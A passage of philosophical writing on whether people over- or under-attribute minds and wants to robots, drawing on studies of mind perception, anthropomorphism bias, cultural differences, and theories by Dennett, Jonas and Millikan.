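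An impression of purpose can be correct even though people see minds too easily. The same tendency operates when we see a dog scratching at a door, and the dog does want to go out. We can test an impression of purpose by changing the circumstances. If someone draws a wall on the screen, the triangle in the film won't go round it, whereas some cleaning robots do go round a chair. That difference doesn't depend on how strongly either one affects us. So the tendency to see minds too easily weakens an argument that humans and robots are alike if it rests on how a machine strikes us, but it has little effect on Dennett's argument, which starts from what human bodies are made of and how they work.

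People may also be biased in the other direction. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* suggests that people expect machines to plan and calculate but regard feeling as a defining feature of humanity. Gray and Wegner's *Feeling robots and human zombies* proposes that human-looking robots may unsettle us because they seem to have minds. People who find that idea unpleasant have a motive to reject it, and those who consider feeling human by definition will deny that a robot feels before looking at what it does.

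But attachment to human uniqueness can't be the whole explanation. Turri's participants treated dolphins and crows much like people, and McLaughlin and Rose's participants treated even a plant as more likely to feel than a robot baby. These responses look more like a bias in favour of living things, or perhaps a correct belief about them. If Jonas was right that only living things have needs of their own, people have good reason to separate animals from robots, even if they can't state it.

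Culture may also influence these judgements. *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception* describes a Japanese tradition in which dolls and scissors can develop minds after long use, and owners may hold a memorial ceremony when they throw them away. It contrasts this with a Christian tradition in which the mind is a special gift from God that artefacts lack. The studies by Turri and by Ladak and colleagues recruited only US residents, so their participants' reluctance to see minds in machines may not be shared elsewhere.

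How much these findings matter to a philosopher depends on the kind of theory she defends. If she claims to describe what we ordinarily mean by "want", people's judgements about computers are direct evidence, and Turri's almost neutral average is awkward for anyone who says the answer is obvious. Those judgements don't count against Millikan's theory, because it isn't about ordinary usage.
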